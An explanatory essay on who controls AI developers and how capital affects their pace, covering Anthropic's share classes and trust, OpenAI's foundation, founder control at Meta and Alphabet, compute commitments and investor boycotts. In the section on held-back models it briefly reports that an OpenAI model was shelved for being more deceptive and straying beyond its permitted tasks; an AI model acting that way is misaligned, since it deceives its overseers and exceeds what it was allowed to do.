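Bostrom wants people around the world to own shares in AI companies partly because owners can influence what a company does. In an ordinary company, shareholders with more than half the votes can replace the board, and the new board can replace the chief executive. But among the leading AI developers, founders can outvote everyone else at Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, and a non-profit appoints OpenAI's whole board.

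### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only Class A, which carries one vote per share. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote. Class A holders split the other 49.9%, however many shares Anthropic issues, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

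The founders' real share of the vote is higher, because each of them also owns about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion in total. Anthropic has about 13.3 billion shares in issue, but the 28% that Amazon and Google own carry no general vote. That leaves at most 9.6 billion Class A shares, of which the founders own at least 17%, bringing their total to about 59% of the vote.

The extra votes should shrink over time, since each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. But giving shares to charity doesn't always mean giving up the votes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The Class F share keeps its 50.1% in any case, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder who gave away 98% of their shares could still have a say in how to vote it.

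The founders decide by majority how to use the Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes follow the split among the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders could decide the matter. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trustees own no stock in the company, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined them. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on the five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

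The founders' votes normally decide who gets the other three seats. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the trust and the founders can therefore elect every director between them, leaving none for the public to elect.

The trust's majority, four seats out of seven, is also less secure than it appears. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for one designated seat and let the employees decide, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, a co-founder and Dario's sister, sits on the committee. Employees other than the founders vote through their own class of stock, Class E.

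On Anthropic's board, the trust can fill three seats alone, the founders can fill three, and employees may decide who fills the seventh. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left.

The trust lost its board majority when one of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and it had not replaced him by late October. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the LessWrong user loops worked out that this left three directors on each side, and that the company charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. The trust could have regained its majority by filling the seat.

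Outsiders can do very little to change these arrangements. The trust's share has no expiry date, and before the public offering, turning it into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholders. Stokel-Walker reports that changes still need agreement from several parties. If the founders' share disappears, ordinary shareholders could elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. However, the board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so shareholders couldn't replace all of these directors at once.

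Anthropic's earlier investors had to approve the founders' control, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Investors have had little financial reason to insist on votes. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. This doesn't prove that founder control makes companies more profitable, because popular founders may be able to demand more control.

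### Who can stop a release

Anthropic's executives decide whether to release a model. Testers first examine whether it could help people carry out cyberattacks. Under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then make the final judgement on whether the risk assessment and the plans for release are adequate. However, both the board and the trust must approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' systems already create the danger (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*).

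That exception covers an important case, a race in which each developer can correctly say that its own model adds little to the risk while the total risk keeps rising. But the rule applies only if someone in the company recognises that the argument relies on this claim. Sharma also asks who would settle a disagreement between managers, directors and trustees, and who would check that the approvals came first.

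Outside that case, the trust has no direct power to stop a model. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise and can replace directors, who could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This might change the company's policy over some months, but it is of little use against a release that is days away.

The board can act faster. Delaware law puts a company's directors in charge of its business, so a majority of them could order a delay. Two directors whom the trust chose, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, serve on the board's safety and risk committee. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board on a dangerous release.

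### What a fund with 5% could do

Suppose a pension fund owns 5% of Anthropic's Class A shares and believes that the next model would help people make biological weapons. At the offer price, the stake would have cost as much as $40 billion. Class A holds 49.9% of the general vote, so the fund casts about 2.5% of it. If the founders were deadlocked, the Class F votes would follow the Class A votes, and the fund's influence would double to 5%.

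Neither percentage would let the fund block the release, because shareholders don't vote on releases. The fund could ask them to vote on a proposal for a stricter safety policy, but such votes are usually advisory. Federal rules also require even a large shareholder to hold its stock for at least a year before submitting a proposal, so a fund that bought in the public offering would have to wait until November 2027.

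An outside investor or group can sue to enforce the trust agreement if it has at least 10% of the relevant votes, excluding the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own. It must have held its shares for a year and must keep them throughout the case. To reach 10%, our fund would need allies with about as many shares as it has. Together they would also have to show that someone had broken the trust agreement, and releasing a dangerous model might not break it.

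Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives the fund another way to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders with $2 million of stock in a listed company of this kind can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public interest. The fund has up to 20,000 times that amount. But the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. Directors who had read a risk assessment and allowed the release would probably win. Someone the model injured couldn't bring this kind of case without owning stock.

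The fund could also pressure managers in private. An investor that owns more than 5% of a class of voting stock must disclose its stake, and it faces stricter disclosure rules if it tries to influence control of the company. In February 2025, US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff indicated that threatening to vote against directors unless a company changed its policy could count as such an attempt. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the guidance.

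As a last resort, the fund could sell its shares, but the buyer would be someone less worried about biological weapons, and Anthropic would keep the money it had already raised. The fund's best chance is therefore to persuade a trustee or a founder, and a respected biologist with no shares might do that just as well.

A business partner without votes can have more influence than shareholders who have them. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo. A developer has more reason to listen to a funder who has yet to pay than to one who already has. But revenue targets work against safety, because they give the developer a reason to release its model.

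Selling shares to the public at least made Anthropic more open. In early October, loops complained that the trust agreement was secret and urged the company to publish it. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus, so investors now know that they need 10% to enforce it.

### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's business, as OpenAI confirmed in an agreement with California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and the other investors therefore can't replace the board, even if they all agree. The foundation holds this power separately from its 26% stake, since an owner with 26% of an ordinary company could lose every vote.

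Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation also has a direct way to stop a release. According to Stokel-Walker, the agreement lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee demand changes to safety procedures and halt a model, even one that otherwise meets the company's safety thresholds. Normally an internal group assesses the risks, and chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can overrule that decision.

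Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax and charity law, thinks the agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have made the foundation mainly a grantmaker. She worries that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

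Overlapping directors are only part of the problem, because the foundation itself gains when OpenAI makes money. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, its stake is worth about $325 billion on paper. If halting a model cut the company's value by 10%, the foundation would lose $32.5 billion that it could have spent on charity. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, though their power is weaker than the foundation's.

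### November 2023

OpenAI's investors had no legal control over the company in November 2023. A six-person non-profit board governed it, and Microsoft, which had promised about $13 billion, had no seat. On 17 November, four of the six dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Investors and staff had other ways to apply pressure. Some investors considered suing the board. Microsoft offered Altman a job running a new AI laboratory and said it would hire colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman came back and the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four board members who had dismissed Altman, also signed.

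Many of the employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Some surely signed out of loyalty to Altman or because they thought the board had acted badly. Nobody knows how many would have left.

OpenAI's board could legally have refused to reinstate Sam Altman. It would then have governed a company with perhaps 70 employees, while Microsoft, which already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, would have employed most of the people who knew how to develop it. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and only one of the directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the new board.

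An outside law firm that reviewed the events for the new board reported in March 2024 that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. It also found that the old board had acted within its authority. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the two explanations overlap, since directors can't judge safety when they don't trust the information they get.

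OpenAI's board had also explained itself very badly. A board that published clear evidence of danger might keep more employees on its side. But the case suggests that a legal right to halt a model is much weaker if the people who build it can leave together for a rich competitor. Anthropic has given its employees a vote on one director, which formalizes a little of the power that OpenAI's employees used in 2023. Anthropic's employees also own about $232 billion of its stock, so they wouldn't be neutral judges of a costly delay.

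### Founder control at Alphabet and Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, owns about 13.5% of the company but has about 61% of the votes, because almost all of his shares carry ten votes each and other shareholders' carry one. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, with a little over a tenth of its stock. They no longer run the company from day to day, but together they can replace the board that supervises its executives.

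Unlike Anthropic's founders, these founders can lose control by selling shares. If Zuckerberg's stake fell below about 9.1%, his ten-vote shares would no longer carry half of the votes. But he doesn't need to persuade six colleagues before using his votes, as an Anthropic founder does.

| Company | Who has the decisive votes | Who chooses the directors | Who can halt a release |
|---|---|---|---|
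| Anthropic | Seven co-founders: 50.1%, plus their ordinary shares | Trust: four seats, one of which may need employees' approval; founders: three | Executives; a majority of the board |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, through special rights | OpenAI Foundation: all seats | Executives; the foundation's safety committee |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin: just over half | Page and Brin, if they agree | Executives; a majority of the board |
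| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg: about 61% | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg; a majority of a board he can replace |

Alphabet and Meta are ordinary companies with no public benefit charter. Google printed its motto, "Don't be evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) notes that it wasn't legally binding. Neither company has a body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation that could check the founders' power.

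### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders have begun to submit proposals about AI at the annual meetings of large technology companies. The AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they used AI and what ethical guidelines they followed. The investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet to report on the risk that generative AI would spread false information. A conservative group, the National Legal and Policy Center, asked Microsoft about the risks of using improperly obtained data to train AI.

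None of these proposals passed. If the founders voted against them and all other shareholders voted, support among outside shareholders was *s* / (1 − *f*), where *s* is the reported support and *f* is the founders' share of the votes. At Meta, where support was 17% and Zuckerberg had 61% of the votes, this gives an estimate of 0.17 / 0.39, or more than 40%.

| Meeting | Subject of the requested report | Reported support | Estimated support without the founders |
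|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | False information | 21% | 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | Uses and ethics of AI | 38% | 38% |
| Meta, May 2024 | False information | 17% | Over 40% |
| Netflix, June 2024 | Uses and ethics of AI | 43% | 43% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | False information | 18% | Over 35% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Training data | 36% | 36% |

Outside shareholders were about twice as likely to support Arjuna's proposals at Meta as at Microsoft, even though the proposals seemed to do worse at Meta. The estimates for Meta and Alphabet are probably too low, because many small shareholders don't vote. A director who saw only the reported 17% might easily conclude that hardly any shareholders were worried.

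These votes show that many investors want to know more about AI. Every proposal asked for a report and none asked a company to delay a model, so the votes aren't evidence that investors want less AI. A proposal for a delay might not reach a vote, because federal rules let companies leave out proposals that deal with their ordinary business. Apple tried to use this rule against the AFL-CIO's proposal, but the SEC's staff refused to support Apple. For the season that began in October 2025, the staff stopped ruling on most such disputes, which made it easier for companies to leave proposals out.

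The largest outside voters are usually BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. They invest other people's money, much of it through index funds, and usually decide how to vote the shares. Together they control a quarter of the votes in a typical large company. At Meta or Anthropic, the founders have around 60% of the votes, so a quarter of the outsiders' votes would be only about 10% of the total. Index funds also can't easily threaten to sell, because they don't choose which shares they hold.

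These managers have also shown little interest in using their votes this way. In the year to June 2024, BlackRock supported about 4% of the environmental and social proposals it voted on, and Vanguard supported none of the 400 it considered at American companies. The managers say many of those proposals were badly written or unnecessary, and they may be right. But even if every share in Meta carried one vote, the company's biggest voters would probably not use that power to slow down its AI work.

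### What the founders' votes protect

Founders who can't lose a shareholder vote can make decisions that their investors oppose. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that its directors had to accept, even if they thought he would be a bad owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh considerations other than price, and Anthropic's founders could also vote against a sale. This protection is valuable for a company that might one day need to delay a very profitable model.

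A founder who controls a company can keep funding a project despite shareholders' objections, as Mark Zuckerberg did at Meta. In 2022, Meta's virtual-reality division lost almost $14 billion and the company's share price fell by nearly two-thirds. An investor published an open letter asking Zuckerberg to spend less, but nobody could force him to. He cut 11,000 jobs that November, perhaps partly because of the falling share price, but the division went on losing more than $10 billion a year. A founder with this much control could also defy shareholders to spend money on safety, or to get ahead in AI when they would prefer caution.

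Founders also have their own reasons to hurry. At the offer price, each Anthropic co-founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion. The pledge to give away 80% weakens that motive, but each would still keep about $4 billion, and the gifts get larger if the company does well. Voting control can't protect founders from competition either. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that Chinese rivals might lead Anthropic and OpenAI to reconsider their safeguards. She also described Silicon Valley as an echo chamber where people "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity".

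Taking votes away from ordinary shareholders probably does little to reduce safety at present, because those shareholders rarely ask for caution and activist investors often ask for higher profits. It would do more harm if the founders became reckless. At Meta, nobody could remove Zuckerberg. Anthropic's trust could try to change the majority of the board, but the founders and employees might be able to stop it.

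A company could stay protected from investors and still add a check on its founders. Sharma recommends that boards specify who can pause a release and who can override the pause, and require a written record of the reasons before the model is released. He also wants the finance chief to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, and managers who bypass the rules to face consequences. Anthropic could go further and let its trustees delay a release, as OpenAI's safety committee already can, while the founders keep their 50.1%.

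## Does the need for capital speed up or slow down AI development?

Investors who can't outvote a company's founders can still refuse to fund it. AI developers need so much money that nervous investors could in principle slow them down. So far the need for capital has mostly sped up development, because developers have to promise rapid growth to get the computers they want.

Advanced models run on specialised chips in data centres that take years to plan and build. A developer therefore signs long contracts for computing before it knows how many customers it will have. Its business must become much larger to afford the payments, so it releases better models to increase sales. Better models attract more use, which requires more chips, so the developer signs another contract.

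Anthropic's accounts show most of these steps. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025. A year later it spent 55% of its revenue, because sales had grown faster than the bills it had agreed to in advance. Usage-based payments made up 83% of sales in 2025, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of the prospectus, so customers can cut their spending almost immediately. Revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after revenue more than doubled in the second. Mowshowitz thinks the slowdown was partly because users disliked several Claude models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

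Some of the pressure comes from customers. Demand for Anthropic's software-writing tool Claude Code and its office assistant Cowork took the company by surprise, and it scrambled for more computers, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. A developer without outside investors would want more computers too, but it would get them later because it would have to save up first.

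Capital also affects what developers build. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, argue that competition for markets causes the risks that matter and leads companies to release technology too early. They point to social media, which began by connecting people and later kept them scrolling to sell advertisements. Their article treats runaway AI as a rival account of the risks that doesn't belong in company filings, but the two accounts are compatible, because a company in a hurry to sell is more likely to release a model it doesn't understand.

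### What $895 billion of commitments means

By November 2026 Anthropic had disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, against third-quarter revenue of just under $17 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

The ratio makes Anthropic's position look worse than it is, because it compares many years of bills with three months of income. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, according to Zinner, while a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $68 billion. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) puts the amount due before the end of 2030 at $448 billion. That leaves an average of about $116 billion a year after the first year, or 1.7 times the current annual rate of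 revenue. A company that has just grown by 47% in three months could plausibly reach that, although it has other costs and will probably sign more contracts.

The third quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion is also misleading, because most of it was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. The operating loss was only $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

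Some of the commitments are much firmer than others. The table combines figures from Zinner, Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), and KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

| Supplier | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Google, to July 2033 | At least $121.3 billion | Anthropic owes it even if it uses less |
| Amazon, to April 2036 | At least $110.0 billion | Anthropic owes it even if it uses less |
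| Microsoft, to May 2033 | At least $44.9 billion | The same, but Anthropic can cancel capacity that never arrives |
| Broadcom, five-year chip lease | $125.2 billion | A default could make much of it due at once |
| SpaceX, into 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion | Either side can cancel at 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic can leave its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaks them. But as Sean points out, Anthropic pays as the capacity arrives, so it also pays later if a data centre is delayed.

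Anthropic can afford to hold back its next model for three months to test it further. It would owe its suppliers about $18 billion for the quarter whether or not it released the model, and it would still earn revenue from its older models. If the new model would have raised revenue by a fifth, the delay would cost about $3.4 billion in sales. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its public offering and kept about $117 billion of what it raised. Together these would pay its committed bills for about two and a half years, even if revenue covered only its other costs.

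Shareholders could still lose a lot from a delay. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic needed between $345 billion and $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its June valuation of $965 billion. That implies growth of roughly 50% to 60% a year from the third-quarter rate. If a delay set the company back by three months and it never caught up, its revenue at any later date would be about 10% lower. If its value fell in proportion, shareholders would lose $150 billion of the $1.5 trillion that investors thought Anthropic was worth at the offering, more than forty times the lost sales.

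The cost of a delay would depend mostly on whether the customers who left came back, which nobody can know in advance. Usage billing makes it easy for them to leave and to return. The $895 billion is therefore a poor guide to that cost, but it does show how much growth Anthropic has bet on, and the share price depends on that growth too. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that if managers made a costly decision for the sake of safety, "the stock price will react" and investors would have reasons to press them. The founders' votes protect them from being replaced, but a falling price would still hurt employees who hold shares and make it harder to raise money again.

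### Suppliers that finance their customers

In supplier financing, a supplier lends a customer money to buy its products, guarantees the customer's debts or buys the customer's shares. General Motors has lent money to car buyers since 1919. Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, has offered Anthropic all three.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one of these arrangements, for chips called TPUs that will draw more than a gigawatt of power.

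1. Anthropic promises to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company that exists only for this deal borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, led by funds that the asset manager Apollo runs, and buys the chips as they arrive.
3. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the investors.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It then covers what is still missing on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

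The largest part of the debt with Broadcom's guarantee pays investors 5.75% a year, while the part without it pays 8.5%. Investors with the guarantee are also repaid first, which explains some of the difference, so the guarantee is worth at most 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on the $24 billion that pays 5.75%.

Google has done something similar for buildings. Five data centre projects borrowed $15.2 billion before construction began. Fluidstack will rent the sites and lease space to Anthropic, and Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Investors put up much of this money in early 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was still around $9 billion a year. Epoch AI concluded in August that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing.

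Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion directly. Anthropic would pay part of its chip rent with notes instead of cash, and the notes could later convert into Anthropic shares. Rijo found in the contract that the interest rate is 9%, or 13% during a breach of the agreement. Interest is added to the debt, so a billion dollars of rent paid this way would grow to about $1.56 billion over five years at the lower rate. Anthropic can't draw the loan in cash, so it can use it to rent more chips but not to hire more safety researchers.

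These deals give both sides leverage. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Broadcom's double role creates "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing. If Anthropic missed certain payments, much of its lease could fall due immediately, just as it lost access to part of the loan. But Broadcom expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027. Spread evenly, the $125.2 billion lease would come to $25 billion a year, equal to more than a fifth of the AI chip revenue Broadcom projects for 2027. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock at the public offering. A supplier with this much at stake would probably rather renegotiate than ruin its customer, and that willingness could help a developer that wanted to pause.

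The conditions for new money, however, are tied to growth. Google can still provide another $10 billion, depending partly on Anthropic's recent revenue. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. AMD's remaining $2.5 billion depends on the delivery and deployment of its chips. Testing its models more thoroughly would not help Anthropic meet any of these conditions, and might delay meeting them if it held up a release. As Zinner notes, there is no evidence that a supplier has used its contractual rights to pressure Anthropic.

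Supplier financing can make a whole industry fragile. Robert Leitao of Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing looked like "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support it all. If one of them failed, its suppliers would lose a customer, a borrower and the value of their shares in it at the same time.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors became much more nervous in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*). A leading index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*). After another bad day on 4 December, the Nasdaq was slightly lower than a month earlier.

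A falling share price can slow an AI developer by making it harder to raise money. If the price falls 12%, the developer has to sell about 14% more shares to raise the same amount, which leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Lenders may also ask for higher interest. Alphabet and Meta are less affected because advertising pays for most of their AI work.

There is little public evidence that the November crash slowed anyone's construction or training. Anthropic sold $119.5 billion of shares within about two weeks of the crash, at a price above its original range. The stock dipped below the offer price within a week but was about 45% above that price by 4 December, Fortune reported. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in November. Anthropic's commitments to suppliers did not shrink either. Its minimum payments to Google rose from $114.5 billion in the October prospectus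 to $121.3 billion a week later, and its total commitments were still around $900 billion at the offering.

Two months is a short time, though. Developers and their suppliers had already signed contracts for the data centres that will open next year, and any cuts would probably show up first in projects nobody has announced. Companies without Anthropic's appeal to investors may have found it harder to raise money that autumn. A fall of this size did not visibly slow AI, but it is too early to conclude that share prices can't.

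Even a much bigger crash would be a poor substitute for a safety policy. Reuters (2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. None of these concerns has much to do with which models are dangerous. A crash would hit companies with weak finances hardest, whether they were careful or reckless, and a developer short of cash might cut safety research before a product that was about to earn money. The slowdown would also end when prices recovered, whether or not anyone had solved the technical problems.

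The telecommunications bust shows what can happen to a bankrupt company's equipment. Global Crossing, which had laid fibre-optic cables around the world, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with over $22 billion in reported assets. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million. The cables kept working, and internet companies benefited from the cheap capacity for years. A bankrupt AI developer's chips would also keep running, although they would age much faster than cable, and a competitor with lower standards could buy them.

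Politicians might use a crash to pass stricter rules, or they might drop rules to help the industry recover. A crash would at least give safety researchers some time, but nobody could plan when it would start or how long it would last.

### Models that companies held back

Commercial developers do sometimes hold back a product for safety reasons. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do.

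This is good evidence that a company under heavy pressure to grow can still hold back a model. The model was close to release, a competitor was preparing the largest public offering in history, and OpenAI gave its reason publicly. But the delay was short, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI also said that month, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

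OpenAI has no public share price, so nobody could watch investors react to the news, but they did not visibly punish the company. It was worth about $840 billion in February, including the money it had just raised, and its reported valuation in November was about 50% higher. This doesn't show that investors approved of the decision. OpenAI's other products were still selling, and investors may have cared much more about those or assumed that a better model would soon follow.

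Anthropic's experience with an earlier model, Claude Mythos, was similar. In April 2026 the company judged Mythos too risky for public release. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, put its valuation then at around $380 billion and said it was reportedly preparing to go public. By June the valuation was $965 billion, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Holding back Mythos evidently didn't scare investors away, but it probably didn't cause the increase either, since Anthropic's revenue rose from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May, according to Epoch AI.

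A company can also gain from announcing that its model is too dangerous to sell, because investors learn from the announcement how capable the model is. Nolan thought Anthropic's unusual stance could benefit the company in the long run. A few short, well-publicised delays are therefore a weak test of whether investors will tolerate caution. A harder test would be a delay of a year, with no successor ready and a competitor already selling something similar.

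### What Anthropic tells investors about speed

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company would pace both training and release, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. In a September essay, he had called building AI too fast "reckless".

The prospectus is more guarded than the speech. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development unilaterally. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants the rest of its pacing proposals to apply to the whole industry. The speech and the prospectus are compatible if Amodei meant that Anthropic would delay a particular model it thought unsafe while still pushing ahead with its research overall. Investors who heard only the speech could easily have expected more restraint.

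Anthropic's reluctance makes sense because a competitor could overtake it during the delay. That same week, Sam Altman described the rivalry between developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it a bad thing. Both chief executives say they want more caution, but competition between their companies is one reason they find it hard to be cautious.

Mowshowitz also says the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to do the research that produces better AI. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In the same document, it warns that its models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

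Automated research would make capital matter even more to the speed of AI development. At present, a developer with unlimited money would still run short of good researchers, who take years to train. If AI can do their work, the developer can get more research done by buying more computing power. Investors would then have more influence over the pace of progress, in either direction, while safety staff would have less time to check each new model.

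### Refusing to invest

Investors who dislike this can refuse to buy AI shares. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) examines how much such refusals raise a company's cost of capital, the return that investors require for funding it. When some investors sell a company's shares, others buy them. The buyers then hold more of one industry than they would otherwise choose, so they require a slightly higher return for the extra risk. If there are many buyers, each takes on only a little more, and the company's cost of capital barely rises.

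Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that divestment had raised the cost of capital of the companies it targeted by less than 0.005 percentage points. Investors with more than 80% of all investable wealth would have to divest to raise it by one percentage point. They also couldn't detect an effect on a company's value when it gained or lost its status as a socially responsible investment.

A simplified version of their model shows why the effect is so small. The cost of capital rises by about *P* × *v* × *d* × (1 − *ρ*²) × *θ* / (1 − *θ*). Here *P* is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, *v* is the ratio of the variance of the industry's returns (a measure of risk) to that of the whole market's, and *d* is the industry's share of the stock market. The correlation between the industry and other shares is *ρ*, and *θ* is the share of wealth held by investors who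 refuse to buy the industry's shares. If *ρ* is close to 1, other shares are good substitutes, so the industry's shares add little risk to a buyer's portfolio.

Suppose *P* is 5%, AI developers make up 10% of the market, their shares are twice as volatile as the market (so *v* is 4), and *ρ* is 0.8. The table applies the result to the $119.5 billion of shares that Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold.

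| Share of investors' wealth that refuses | Rise in the cost of capital | Extra return required each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 percentage points | $96 million |
| 50% | 0.72 percentage points | $860 million |
| 80% | 2.88 percentage points | $3.4 billion |

Even if half of all investors refused to invest, the effect would be smaller than the 2.75 percentage points by which Broadcom's guarantee may have reduced the interest rate on debt for some of Anthropic's chips. The comparison between shares and debt is rough, but it suggests that one committed supplier can offset a very large boycott. The model leaves out other effects of a boycott, such as discouraging graduates from joining a company or making politicians more willing to regulate it.

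Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that investors with social aims buy shares and use their votes instead. That is reasonable advice for an ordinary company, but Anthropic's founders have about 59% of the votes, so the public has little influence through the shares it buys.

Early investors have a better case for refusing to invest, because a start-up may have no other source of money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. It raised $124 million, about a thousandth of what the public offering raised. Suppose an investor had refused to put $50 million into that first round, and there was a 40% chance that nobody else would have supplied the money. The refusal would have shrunk the round by $20 million on average, or 16%. Refusing to invest the same $50 million at the public offering would have had almost no effect, since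 buyers wanted more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell.

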